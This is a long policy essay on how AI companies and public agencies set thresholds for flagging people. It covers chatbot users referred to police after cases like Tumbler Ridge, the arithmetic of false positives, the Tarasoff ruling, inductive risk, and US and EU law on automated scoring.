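An AI company that suspects a user of planning violence has little to go on except what the user has typed. It can't question the neighbours or look for guns, so its main decision is whether to pass the conversation to the police, who can. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced this decision in June 2025, when its abuse detection flagged an account for "furtherance of violent activities". The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to AP (2026). The company's threshold for reporting a user was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Staff saw no credible or imminent planning, so OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police.

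On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two members of her family at home and six people at a local school before killing herself. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT, because she had opened a second account. It is hard to say whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police already knew her from earlier mental health calls, so a tip might have led them to check for guns, or they might only have added it to her file.

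### How OpenAI loosened its criteria

After the killings, OpenAI lowered its threshold for referring users to the police, though it kept the words "imminent and credible". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) calls the criteria flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. OpenAI can now refer a user whose messages leave some of these out.

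The April statement describes a process in which software scans what users write and how they behave, and flags possible violations. Trained staff read each flagged conversation along with the surrounding messages and the user's past behaviour, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria and can consult mental health experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but they can't explain themselves if they don't know that OpenAI has contacted the FBI.

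OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say how many users it had scanned, how many flags its staff had reviewed, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including any of these figures.

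OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page does give exact counts of other reports and requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation and received 28 emergency requests for data from governments. If emergency requests continued at that rate, OpenAI volunteered at least 14 times as many tips about violence in the third quarter as it received emergency requests.

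### What happened to people the police arrested

OpenAI cites the case of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer as one of its successes. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that he wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and killing himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on 19 June because they believed he meant to kill the boy before the 20th. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, and said the search had corroborated everything OpenAI supplied.

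The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody because the investigation was running late. He has to wear an electronic tag and may not contact his son. By mid-September he faced no charges, and police were still trying to find out whether he had approached a hitman, as he told ChatGPT he had. Brazilian law does not normally treat planning alone as a crime, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. If the plan was real, the referral may have saved a child a day before the planned attack. But the bottles are weak evidence until a laboratory identifies their contents, and police thought the rope might point to suicide.

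The evidence was stronger in Florida, where a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages in May. Officers visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of threatening and harassing messages he had sent her. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. The court withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an electronic monitor, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

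The man's guilty plea doesn't prove that he would have killed the woman. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). OpenAI's referral still looks right, because the woman's screenshots, which the police could get with one visit, were independent evidence that he was stalking her.

On 3 April 2026, an elite police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg, France, who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to Particle News. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities hospitalized him against his will after his release from custody. The tip came from the FBI, but how the FBI knew about the conversation is unclear, so OpenAI may not have referred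 him.

In the Florida case, police received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the same happened with his client's messages. Leaving out the replies could easily mislead an investigator. If a user asks for a scene about a murder and the chatbot replies with three pages of dialogue, the exchange is obviously fiction, but that may not be obvious from the request alone. Companies could reduce this risk by sending both sides of the conversation.

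### Anthropic's two known referrals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two users to American police within about six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The first user said on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned him. He told a local newspaper he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him.

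The second was a 30-year-old woman in Florida who wrote that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary. She now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so both would probably have met even OpenAI's old threshold. In the first case, though, Anthropic was judging a threat against its own staff. It would have suffered from a missed attack but not from a mistaken police visit, which gives a company a reason to set a lower threshold for threats against itself than for threats against strangers. A four-day wait is also hard to reconcile with an imminent threat. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies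 describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat must be.

### The arithmetic with 500 million users

The inputs to this illustrative calculation don't come from any company. Suppose a detector scores 500 million users over three months. Of these, 125 will seriously injure or kill someone unless somebody stops them, and the detector flags 100 of the 125. Human reviewers spend ten minutes on each flagged user and recognise all 100 dangerous users. The company wants at least half of its referrals to the police to be right, so the reviewers can refer at most 100 harmless people alongside the 100 dangerous ones.

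| False positive rate | Harmless users flagged | Precision of the flags | Full-time reviewers needed | Harmless users that reviewers may wrongly refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000,000 | 0.002% | about 2,080 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 0.02% | about 210 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.2% | about 21 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.001% | 5,000 | 2% | about 2 | 1 in 50 |

A large company could afford the reviewers in any of these rows, but nobody can judge alarming messages from strangers and be wrong only once in 50,000 times. London's face-matching cameras are wrong less often than that, but they rely on much stronger evidence. The software therefore has to screen out nearly all harmless users before a person reads anything, and a threshold that strict will miss some dangerous ones.

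Reviewers will miss some too. If they overlooked 30% of the dangerous users they reviewed, as radiologists did with rare cancers, the company would refer 70 of the 125. Reading a user's other conversations helps, because they may show that the user is writing a novel or has been asking about poisons for weeks. But all of this evidence comes from the same person using the same chatbot, and someone who exaggerates in one conversation may exaggerate in the next.

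### What a mistake costs

The argument for a low threshold is that one missed attacker can kill many people. Suppose that missing an attack is 10,000 times as bad as sending an officer to talk to a harmless person, and that a referral has a one in ten chance of preventing the attack. The expected benefit of referring a real attacker is then 1,000 times the harm of referring a harmless person, so a referral reduces expected harm whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%.

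If police respond with an armed raid or weeks of detention, and this is 100 times as bad for a harmless person as a visit, the effective ratio falls to 10 and the required probability rises to about 9%. The company doesn't control how police respond. Its tip may lead to a conversation on a doorstep in one country and 54 days in custody in another, so a single worldwide threshold can be reasonable in the first country and far too low in the second. The company can at least tell the police how sure it is and what it doesn't know.

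Referrals also affect users who are never reported. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, warns that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which would hide some of the people who most need help. The article adds that OpenAI refers threats against others but not self-harm. That distinction may not reassure someone in distress, since both the Brazilian farmer and the Florida man wrote about killing themselves as well as other people. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in chatbots, the chatbots can't direct them to help and the detector misses some of the people it is meant to find. Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens.

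Milder responses make some referrals unnecessary. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. In April the company also said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify when they may need support. A trusted contact knows things that a reviewer does not, such as whether the user owns a gun or has always talked this way. The contact may also be the intended victim, so notifying them can't replace calling the police when the danger is serious.

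### Why one miss outweighs many false alarms

After an attack, journalists and lawyers look for warnings that somebody ignored. In Tumbler Ridge, they found that OpenAI had flagged the killer eight months earlier, and in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. False alarms are much less visible. Police close the case, the company may never learn the outcome, and a person whom police have just visited over a private conversation has little reason to publicise it.

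A company deciding whether to lower its threshold needs to know about all the users just below it, not only the one who became a killer. Suppose OpenAI had banned 1,000 people that year on evidence similar to that against Van Rootselaar, and the other 999 never hurt anyone. Referring them all would have had a marginal precision of 0.1%, which is worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least 999 times as bad as a needless referral. Given that eight people died, many people would accept that ratio if a referral led to a polite visit, but not if it led to an armed raid. OpenAI knows how many such accounts it banned and could publish the number.

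The law adds to the imbalance, much as it does for banks that report money laundering. American law lets a company disclose messages in an emergency but does not set a standard for when it should, as APPSO points out. Families are suing OpenAI for not reporting a user, and the company has no comparable reason to fear lawsuits from people it reports by mistake.

### Therapists and the duty to protect

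Therapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, decided he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

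In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's criteria are now broader than that, because they don't require the user to mention a target.

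Therapists also have better evidence than AI companies because they meet their patients, ask follow-up questions and can judge whether a threat is out of character. A therapist who wrongly suspects 0.01% of harmless people will probably never raise a false alarm among 100 patients, but the same error rate would produce 50,000 false alarms among 500 million users. Companies therefore have reason to require clearer signs of danger than a therapist would, even if they accept the same moral duty.

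Justice William Clark dissented in *Tarasoff*, arguing that a duty to warn would discourage people from seeking treatment and lead therapists to overstate the danger. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, provides some evidence for his first worry. It compared American states over time and found that laws requiring therapists to warn were associated with about 5% more homicides. Other differences between the states could explain part of that, and people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a therapist. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting always makes people safer.

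### Lawsuits in California and a bill in Canada

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse OpenAI of negligence for not telling the police about Van Rootselaar. Victims' families filed seven, and in September lawyers announced another 30 on behalf of school staff and students (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). The premier of British Columbia said OpenAI had caused the new suits by walking away from mediation, and that the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

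On 18 September Weichel reported that OpenAI had asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases. The company argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raise questions about local policing, mental health care and gun rules. This argument does not address whether OpenAI should have called the police. If the plaintiffs win, other AI companies will have a strong financial reason to lower their thresholds, whether or not the court says how low.

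Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

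In October, the justice minister tabled a statement on the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian group that campaigns for AI safety, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness depends on details still to come. One of those details is how much evidence of danger a company needs before it reports a user to the police.

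## Who should set the threshold, and by what procedure?

Canada's bill does not yet specify how much evidence of danger an AI company needs before it calls the police. Experts in software or violent crime can estimate the chance of an attack. But whether a 1% chance justifies a police visit also depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a needless visit, and their expertise does not settle that comparison.

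### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued about this division of labour for more than 70 years. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". The argument applies directly to thresholds, because flagging someone means treating them, for some practical purpose, as if they were a target.

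Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor who inoculates children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who inoculates pet monkeys, so a single verdict of "safe" can't suit both. Both can use a probability, because each can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong in their own case. A benefits office follows Jeffrey's advice if it reads a file when the chance of fraud reaches 1% but suspends a payment only when it reaches 33%.

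Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 8%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

For detectors, the practical difficulties are more serious than the logical one, because builders make value judgments long before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that scientists run inductive risks when they choose a method and when they classify and interpret data, and that the people who use the results never see those choices. In research on whether chemicals such as dioxins cause cancer in animals, for example, scientists who use a laxer standard of statistical significance catch more of the harmful chemicals but also blame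 more harmless ones. At the IRS, somebody had to decide whether a taxpayer who never replied counted as an error. Philadelphia's researchers had to choose a cost ratio before they could train their model, and a probation officer who receives the finished score cannot remove that judgment from it.

Many scores are not probabilities, and a probability that is right in one place can be wrong in another. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that helps judges decide whom to hold in jail before trial. In some of the places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it, so its thresholds lead judges to detain too many people. Suppose a score meant a 20% chance of violence in the original data, or odds of 1 to 4. With prior odds a tenth as high, the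 same score means odds of 1 to 40, or about 2.4%, but a judge who saw only the 20% figure couldn't tell that the risk was lower.

Users may lack the time or confidence to weigh false alarms against misses themselves. Douglas points out that people treat a scientist's statement as authoritative and act on it. A police officer standing beside a face-matching camera either gets an alert or doesn't, so someone must choose the threshold before a face appears.

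Jeffrey was right that the people who build a detector should not decide how much a mistake matters. But they cannot avoid such judgments just by reporting a score, because some go into the score itself. They need someone with authority to tell them at the start how much each kind of mistake matters, and they have to tell users which judgments the score reflects.

### The candidates

Operators, such as fraud investigators and police officers, know the work best. They see which flags prove wrong when checked, and they can correct a bad setting within a day. But they also have to handle the workload and meet output targets, and they seldom face consequences for a wrong flag. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC staff dropped the employment check because they lacked experienced colleagues to do it, and that they felt empowered to decide this at a working level.

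Thresholds also vary when each office sets its own. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the National Physical Laboratory recommends a similarity threshold of 0.64 for live face matching. The Metropolitan Police allowed 0.6 until July 2024. South Wales Police uses 0.64 and permits a lower setting only with "a full rationale". No force needs a judge's permission to lower its threshold. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says that the police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework" on accuracy.

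Technical staff understand how the two error rates trade off, and only they can say whether a score is calibrated or what cost ratio a threshold implies. But that knowledge doesn't give them the right to decide who should bear the errors. When they work for a supplier, the public may not notice that they have made this decision. Wang and colleagues argue that agencies often fail to recognise that buying a scoring system hands policy-making to its developer. COMPAS, for example, comes from a for-profit company.

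A threshold distributes harm among citizens, which is a good reason to let politicians set it, since citizens can remove them. But missed attackers make news and wrong flags seldom do, so a minister has much the same incentive as a bank or an AI company to set the threshold too low. Many of the people flagged also cannot vote the minister out. For example, the residents of Gaza whom Lavender scored had no vote in Israel.

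Judges are independent of the agency and can hear the other side, so they are well suited to approving serious actions against named people in advance, as they do with search warrants. They are less suited to setting a threshold for thousands of people, because they see a skewed sample of its results. In the United States, most challenges to a search come from defendants on whom the police found something, and innocent drivers who lose an hour rarely sue. When one such driver, Alek Schott, sued, a jury decided his case four and a half years after the stop.

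An independent regulator can compare many operators, employ its own statisticians and demand data. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, wants one for police use of face recognition and similar tools. It would set and enforce standards and give people harmed by the technology a single place to complain and seek redress. Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, would also require independent authorisation for the more sensitive deployments. But a regulator depends on what agencies tell it. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their face-search software for more than a year before the data protection regulator did.

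People who are likely to be flagged know things that the others setting the threshold do not. A parent from Belfast could have told HMRC that many people there fly home through Dublin. Panels that include such people are rare. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because deliberation uses up the time that the software was supposed to save.

Deliberation can be slow. The United States took about ten years, ending in 2014, to agree on new rules for allocating donated kidneys, with patients and surgeons taking part. They rejected an early proposal to rank patients by how many years of life a transplant would add. According to Wang and colleagues, one objection was that the proposal would have given patients whose kidneys failed early a better chance of a transplant, leaving people with kidney trouble less reason to look after themselves. A panel may also represent whichever groups are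 best organised. If it includes people whom the police might stop, it should include victims of crime too.

These candidates should share the decision, and the work divides fairly well among them. The legislature can decide which actions a score may trigger and set a minimum probability for the severe ones. A named senior official, answerable to a minister, can state the cost ratio after hearing from a panel. Technical staff can then convert the ratio into a cut-off, and a regulator can check the results. Courts would approve the most severe actions in advance and hear complaints. Operators could propose changes but not adopt them.

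That procedure is far too elaborate for a bank that wants to text a customer about an odd card payment. The bank can reasonably set the threshold itself, because the customer can reply at once and can switch banks.

### Uses that should have no threshold

Some critics think that asking who should set the threshold wrongly assumes that the system should be used at all. Wang and colleagues object to what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 apparent examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight with especially serious consequences, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-protection score.

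Wang and colleagues tested each example for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of all seven in every one. An accurate prediction may not point to any action that helps. The software often predicts a stand-in, such as arrest, instead of the crime itself. Its data may come from a different population, and much of social life is hard to predict from any data. It makes unequal errors across groups with different base rates. The people scored cannot effectively contest the result, and some learn to game it.

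Their evidence on the limits of prediction is especially awkward for developers. They cite research in which a simple model using two facts about each defendant predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137. Epic, a healthcare company, claimed that its sepsis prediction tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An outside study in 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, found a score of 0.63.

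They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise, and they list 27 questions for the developer to answer. At present, campaigners usually have to prove that a system does harm.

Wang and colleagues make a strong argument for moving the burden of proof, but a weaker one for abolition. They looked for seven flaws in eight systems, and more than half of the 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, though they blame this partly on developers' secrecy. Several of the flaws also affect the judge or caseworker who would decide without software. They accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse. Wang and the same three colleagues have since joined a much larger group to write *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which addresses the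 gap between predicting an outcome and changing it.

One alternative they propose is a partial lottery, which chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If the benefits office that can open only 1,000 cases drew them by lot from the 1,599 people flagged at setting B, it would find about 375 fraudsters, compared with 450 if it took the highest scores. In return, people just above the cut-off could no longer be sure of escaping investigation, and the office would learn how precision varies across the list. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more.

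Their definition covers Chicago's list and the British homicide model, but not software that forecasts places, matches faces or estimates whether someone is currently a militant. It therefore excludes Lavender, although the case for having no threshold is much stronger there than for most of the eight examples.

Gikay opposes bans because they prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that good rules require. He argues that a ban on face recognition would have prevented more than 900 arrests by British police in one year and kept them from testing the software for bias. This argument is good when a mistake means a five-minute conversation, but it doesn't work for killing or imprisoning people, because an agency can study a detector's accuracy in a silent trial without acting on any of its scores.

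Besides severity, Wang and colleagues ask whether a system imposes a burden or offers an opportunity, and whether the person has any choice. A man selected by READI Chicago can refuse its help, but someone whom a court detains because of a forecast cannot refuse detention. He also cannot prove the forecast wrong, because while detained he has no chance to show that he would not have committed the crime. The safest rule is to set no threshold for detention on a forecast alone or for killing on resemblance alone, so that no score can justify either.

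### What the law already fixes

#### The United States

American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, and probable cause to make an arrest or carry out most searches. Neither standard has a numerical definition. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) the Supreme Court called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Federal judges did give figures in a survey that the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982. Their answers averaged roughly 30% for reasonable suspicion and 45% for probable cause, but varied widely. By those averages, the list in setting B, at 38%, would justify stops but not arrests, and the list in setting A, at 8%, would justify neither.

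Judges have some reason to avoid percentages, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and a number can suggest more precision than the evidence has. But their reluctance also means the police don't have to show how often they are wrong. Florida's highest court once required prosecutors to produce a drug dog's record in the field, including its false alerts. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement and held that a dog's training or certification could be enough. The Court reasoned that field records can mislead, because a dog that seems to be wrong may have smelled drugs that the officers didn't find. A police force could use the same argument to defend its software's laboratory results.

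American courts also expect facts about the particular person. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that being near suspected criminals does not by itself justify a search, which is an argument against acting on scores that depend mainly on someone's contacts.

These rules largely do not apply to traffic stops. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), police may stop a driver for any genuine traffic offence, whatever their real motive. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving five miles an hour over the limit, so the Border Patrol's tip about his truck did not have to meet any standard of suspicion.

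#### European courts

The EU's Court of Justice has set conditions on how authorities use scores but has not set numerical thresholds. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about air passengers, the judges upheld the system even though they knew that most automatic matches had been wrong. They required a person to review every match. The criteria must include circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and passengers must be able to learn enough about the criteria to decide whether to go to court. The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, including thresholds, without human review.

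*SCHUFA* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after seeing her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued, as Jeffrey would, that it only supplied a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR forbids such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and it requires safeguards for the person affected. Police investigations come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

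A Dutch system called SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, tax and benefits to identify people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 the Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people scored could check them. An agency in the Netherlands that wants to keep its model secret therefore needs some other way of letting outsiders verify it.

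#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some crime prediction systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when someone supplies or uses a system for predicting crime, the system assesses the risk that a particular person will offend, and it relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Wiggin, a law firm, gives the example of predicting criminal behaviour only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another firm, Stevens & Bolton, describes an exception for software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked directly to a crime.

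The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. An agency might avoid it by adding one relevant fact to a profile, even if that fact barely improved precision. Gikay notes that software that predicts where crime will happen is neither banned nor "high-risk" under the Act, unless it indirectly profiles individuals.

High-risk systems include other police tools for assessing whether someone will offend, and tools that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Their operators will have to appoint competent overseers who are aware of automation bias and have the power to override the output. Suppliers will have to state how accurate the systems are and build in automatic logs. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, these duties have not changed, but lawmakers have postponed them by 16 months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed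 them, attributes the delay to late preparation of technical standards and of national arrangements for enforcing the Act. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the bans already in force continue.

| Rule in the EU | In force in December 2026? |
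|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions, including influential scores | Yes |
| Human review of every match in air passenger data | Yes |
| Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Limits on police use of live face recognition in public places | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Human oversight, logging and accuracy duties for high-risk scoring of people | No, from 2 December 2027 |

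The AI Act allows police to use live face recognition only for listed purposes, such as finding a suspect in a serious crime, and generally only after a court or an independent authority has approved the use. None of these rules applies to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### A workable procedure

The law leaves most agencies free to choose their own number, so they need a way of choosing it that outsiders can check.

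#### Before the detector flags anyone

The agency first names the action that a flag may trigger. If Chicago had approved its list only for offers of help, officers who searched it for suspects after a shooting would have broken a rule. The city would still have had to restrict who could see the scores.

Next, the agency estimates the base rate and says how uncertain the estimate is. The US Social Security Administration delayed more than 110,000 telephone claims and found two probable frauds. It could first have examined 3,000 claims at random. If it had found no fraud, it could have been 95% confident that fewer than one claim in 1,000 was fraudulent, and that screening all 110,000 would find at most about 110 frauds. That limit is far above the two it found, but low enough to raise doubts about delaying every claim.

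Officials may find it easier to state the cost ratio as the number of innocent people they would flag to catch one more target. OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk does not specify this number. If the company said it would accept 200 needless police visits for one referral of a real attacker, its staff would know to refer anyone with more than about a 0.5% chance of attacking, and critics could argue for a different figure.

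If an organisation published a ratio, victims' lawyers would read it out in court after the next attack. That may be one reason so few organisations have stated one. Legislators could help by protecting companies that publish a ratio in good faith and keep to it.

With the base rate, the cost ratio and some test results, the agency can publish how many right and wrong flags it expects. HMRC had what it needed to do this. In its pilot, 46% of the matches were families whom staff either removed through the employment check or later confirmed as eligible. At that rate, about 11,000 of the rollout's 23,794 matches would be such families, who would lose their payments if HMRC dropped the check. The actual number was 14,156, partly because of an accidental five-year look-back that the forecast could not have allowed for. Even so, an official who had to approve an expected 11,000 wrongful suspensions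 would surely have hesitated. The National Audit Office found that HMRC's equality assessment had foreseen only a small administrative burden on eligible claimants.

Someone with no output target should set the threshold. According to the Israeli officers, superiors who demanded more targets from Lavender's operators could get them by letting the required score fall. If a separate authority had controlled the score, the superiors would have had to ask it for a lower one, and it could have refused. In an army, the authority and the superiors would still answer to the same chief of staff, so the separation would weaken the pressure without removing it. Real emergencies need an exception, such as a lower threshold that lapses after 48 hours unless the authority renews it.

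#### Once the detector is running

A trial should compare the detector with the method it would replace, and the agency should decide beforehand what counts as success. Amsterdam did both with Smart Check and dropped it when it performed no better than caseworkers.

A trial supports only the version of the process that the agency tested, so the agency should run a new trial if it introduces a new rule or omits a check. British law required HMRC to run a pilot before using the travel data widely, and a government board reviewed the results. But the board's remit covered data sharing, not how HMRC handled cases, and the National Audit Office notes that HMRC did not have to tell the board when it changed the process.

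The agency also needs a stopping rule, which states in advance what result will halt the scheme. HMRC could have promised to open 200 cases, resolve them all, and stop if fewer than 100 claimants proved ineligible. It would have expected 122 ineligible claimants at the pilot's success rate of 61%, and 76 at the rollout's 38%. At either rate, the risk of making the wrong decision by chance would have been less than 1 in 1,000. HMRC would have had to wait for all 200 results because eligible families' cases closed first.

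Waiting five months, about the time HMRC needed to settle most of its cases, would have cost between about £4 million and £13 million, based on its original estimate that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to claimants who had left the UK. HMRC called that estimate conservative. Waiting would also have meant that the untested process put 200 families at risk instead of 23,794.

A log should record every change to the threshold, the data or the checks, along with the date, reason, expected effect and approver. With access to such a log, the regulator would have known in October 2024 that British police chiefs had reversed their stricter face-search threshold. A log kept by hand misses changes nobody knows about, such as HMRC's five-year look-back. Software that automatically compares the current settings with those in the trial would catch many of them.

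Finally, the agency pays people it wrongly flagged and harmed, without making them prove distress. HMRC compensated 51 people. An automatic £50 for each of the 14,156 eligible families would have cost about £708,000, or 1.2% of what the rollout saved. The payment would also charge part of the cost of a wrong flag to the budget of the people who choose the threshold. But paying for every error it admits gives the agency a reason to admit fewer, so the regulator should decide which flags were wrong.
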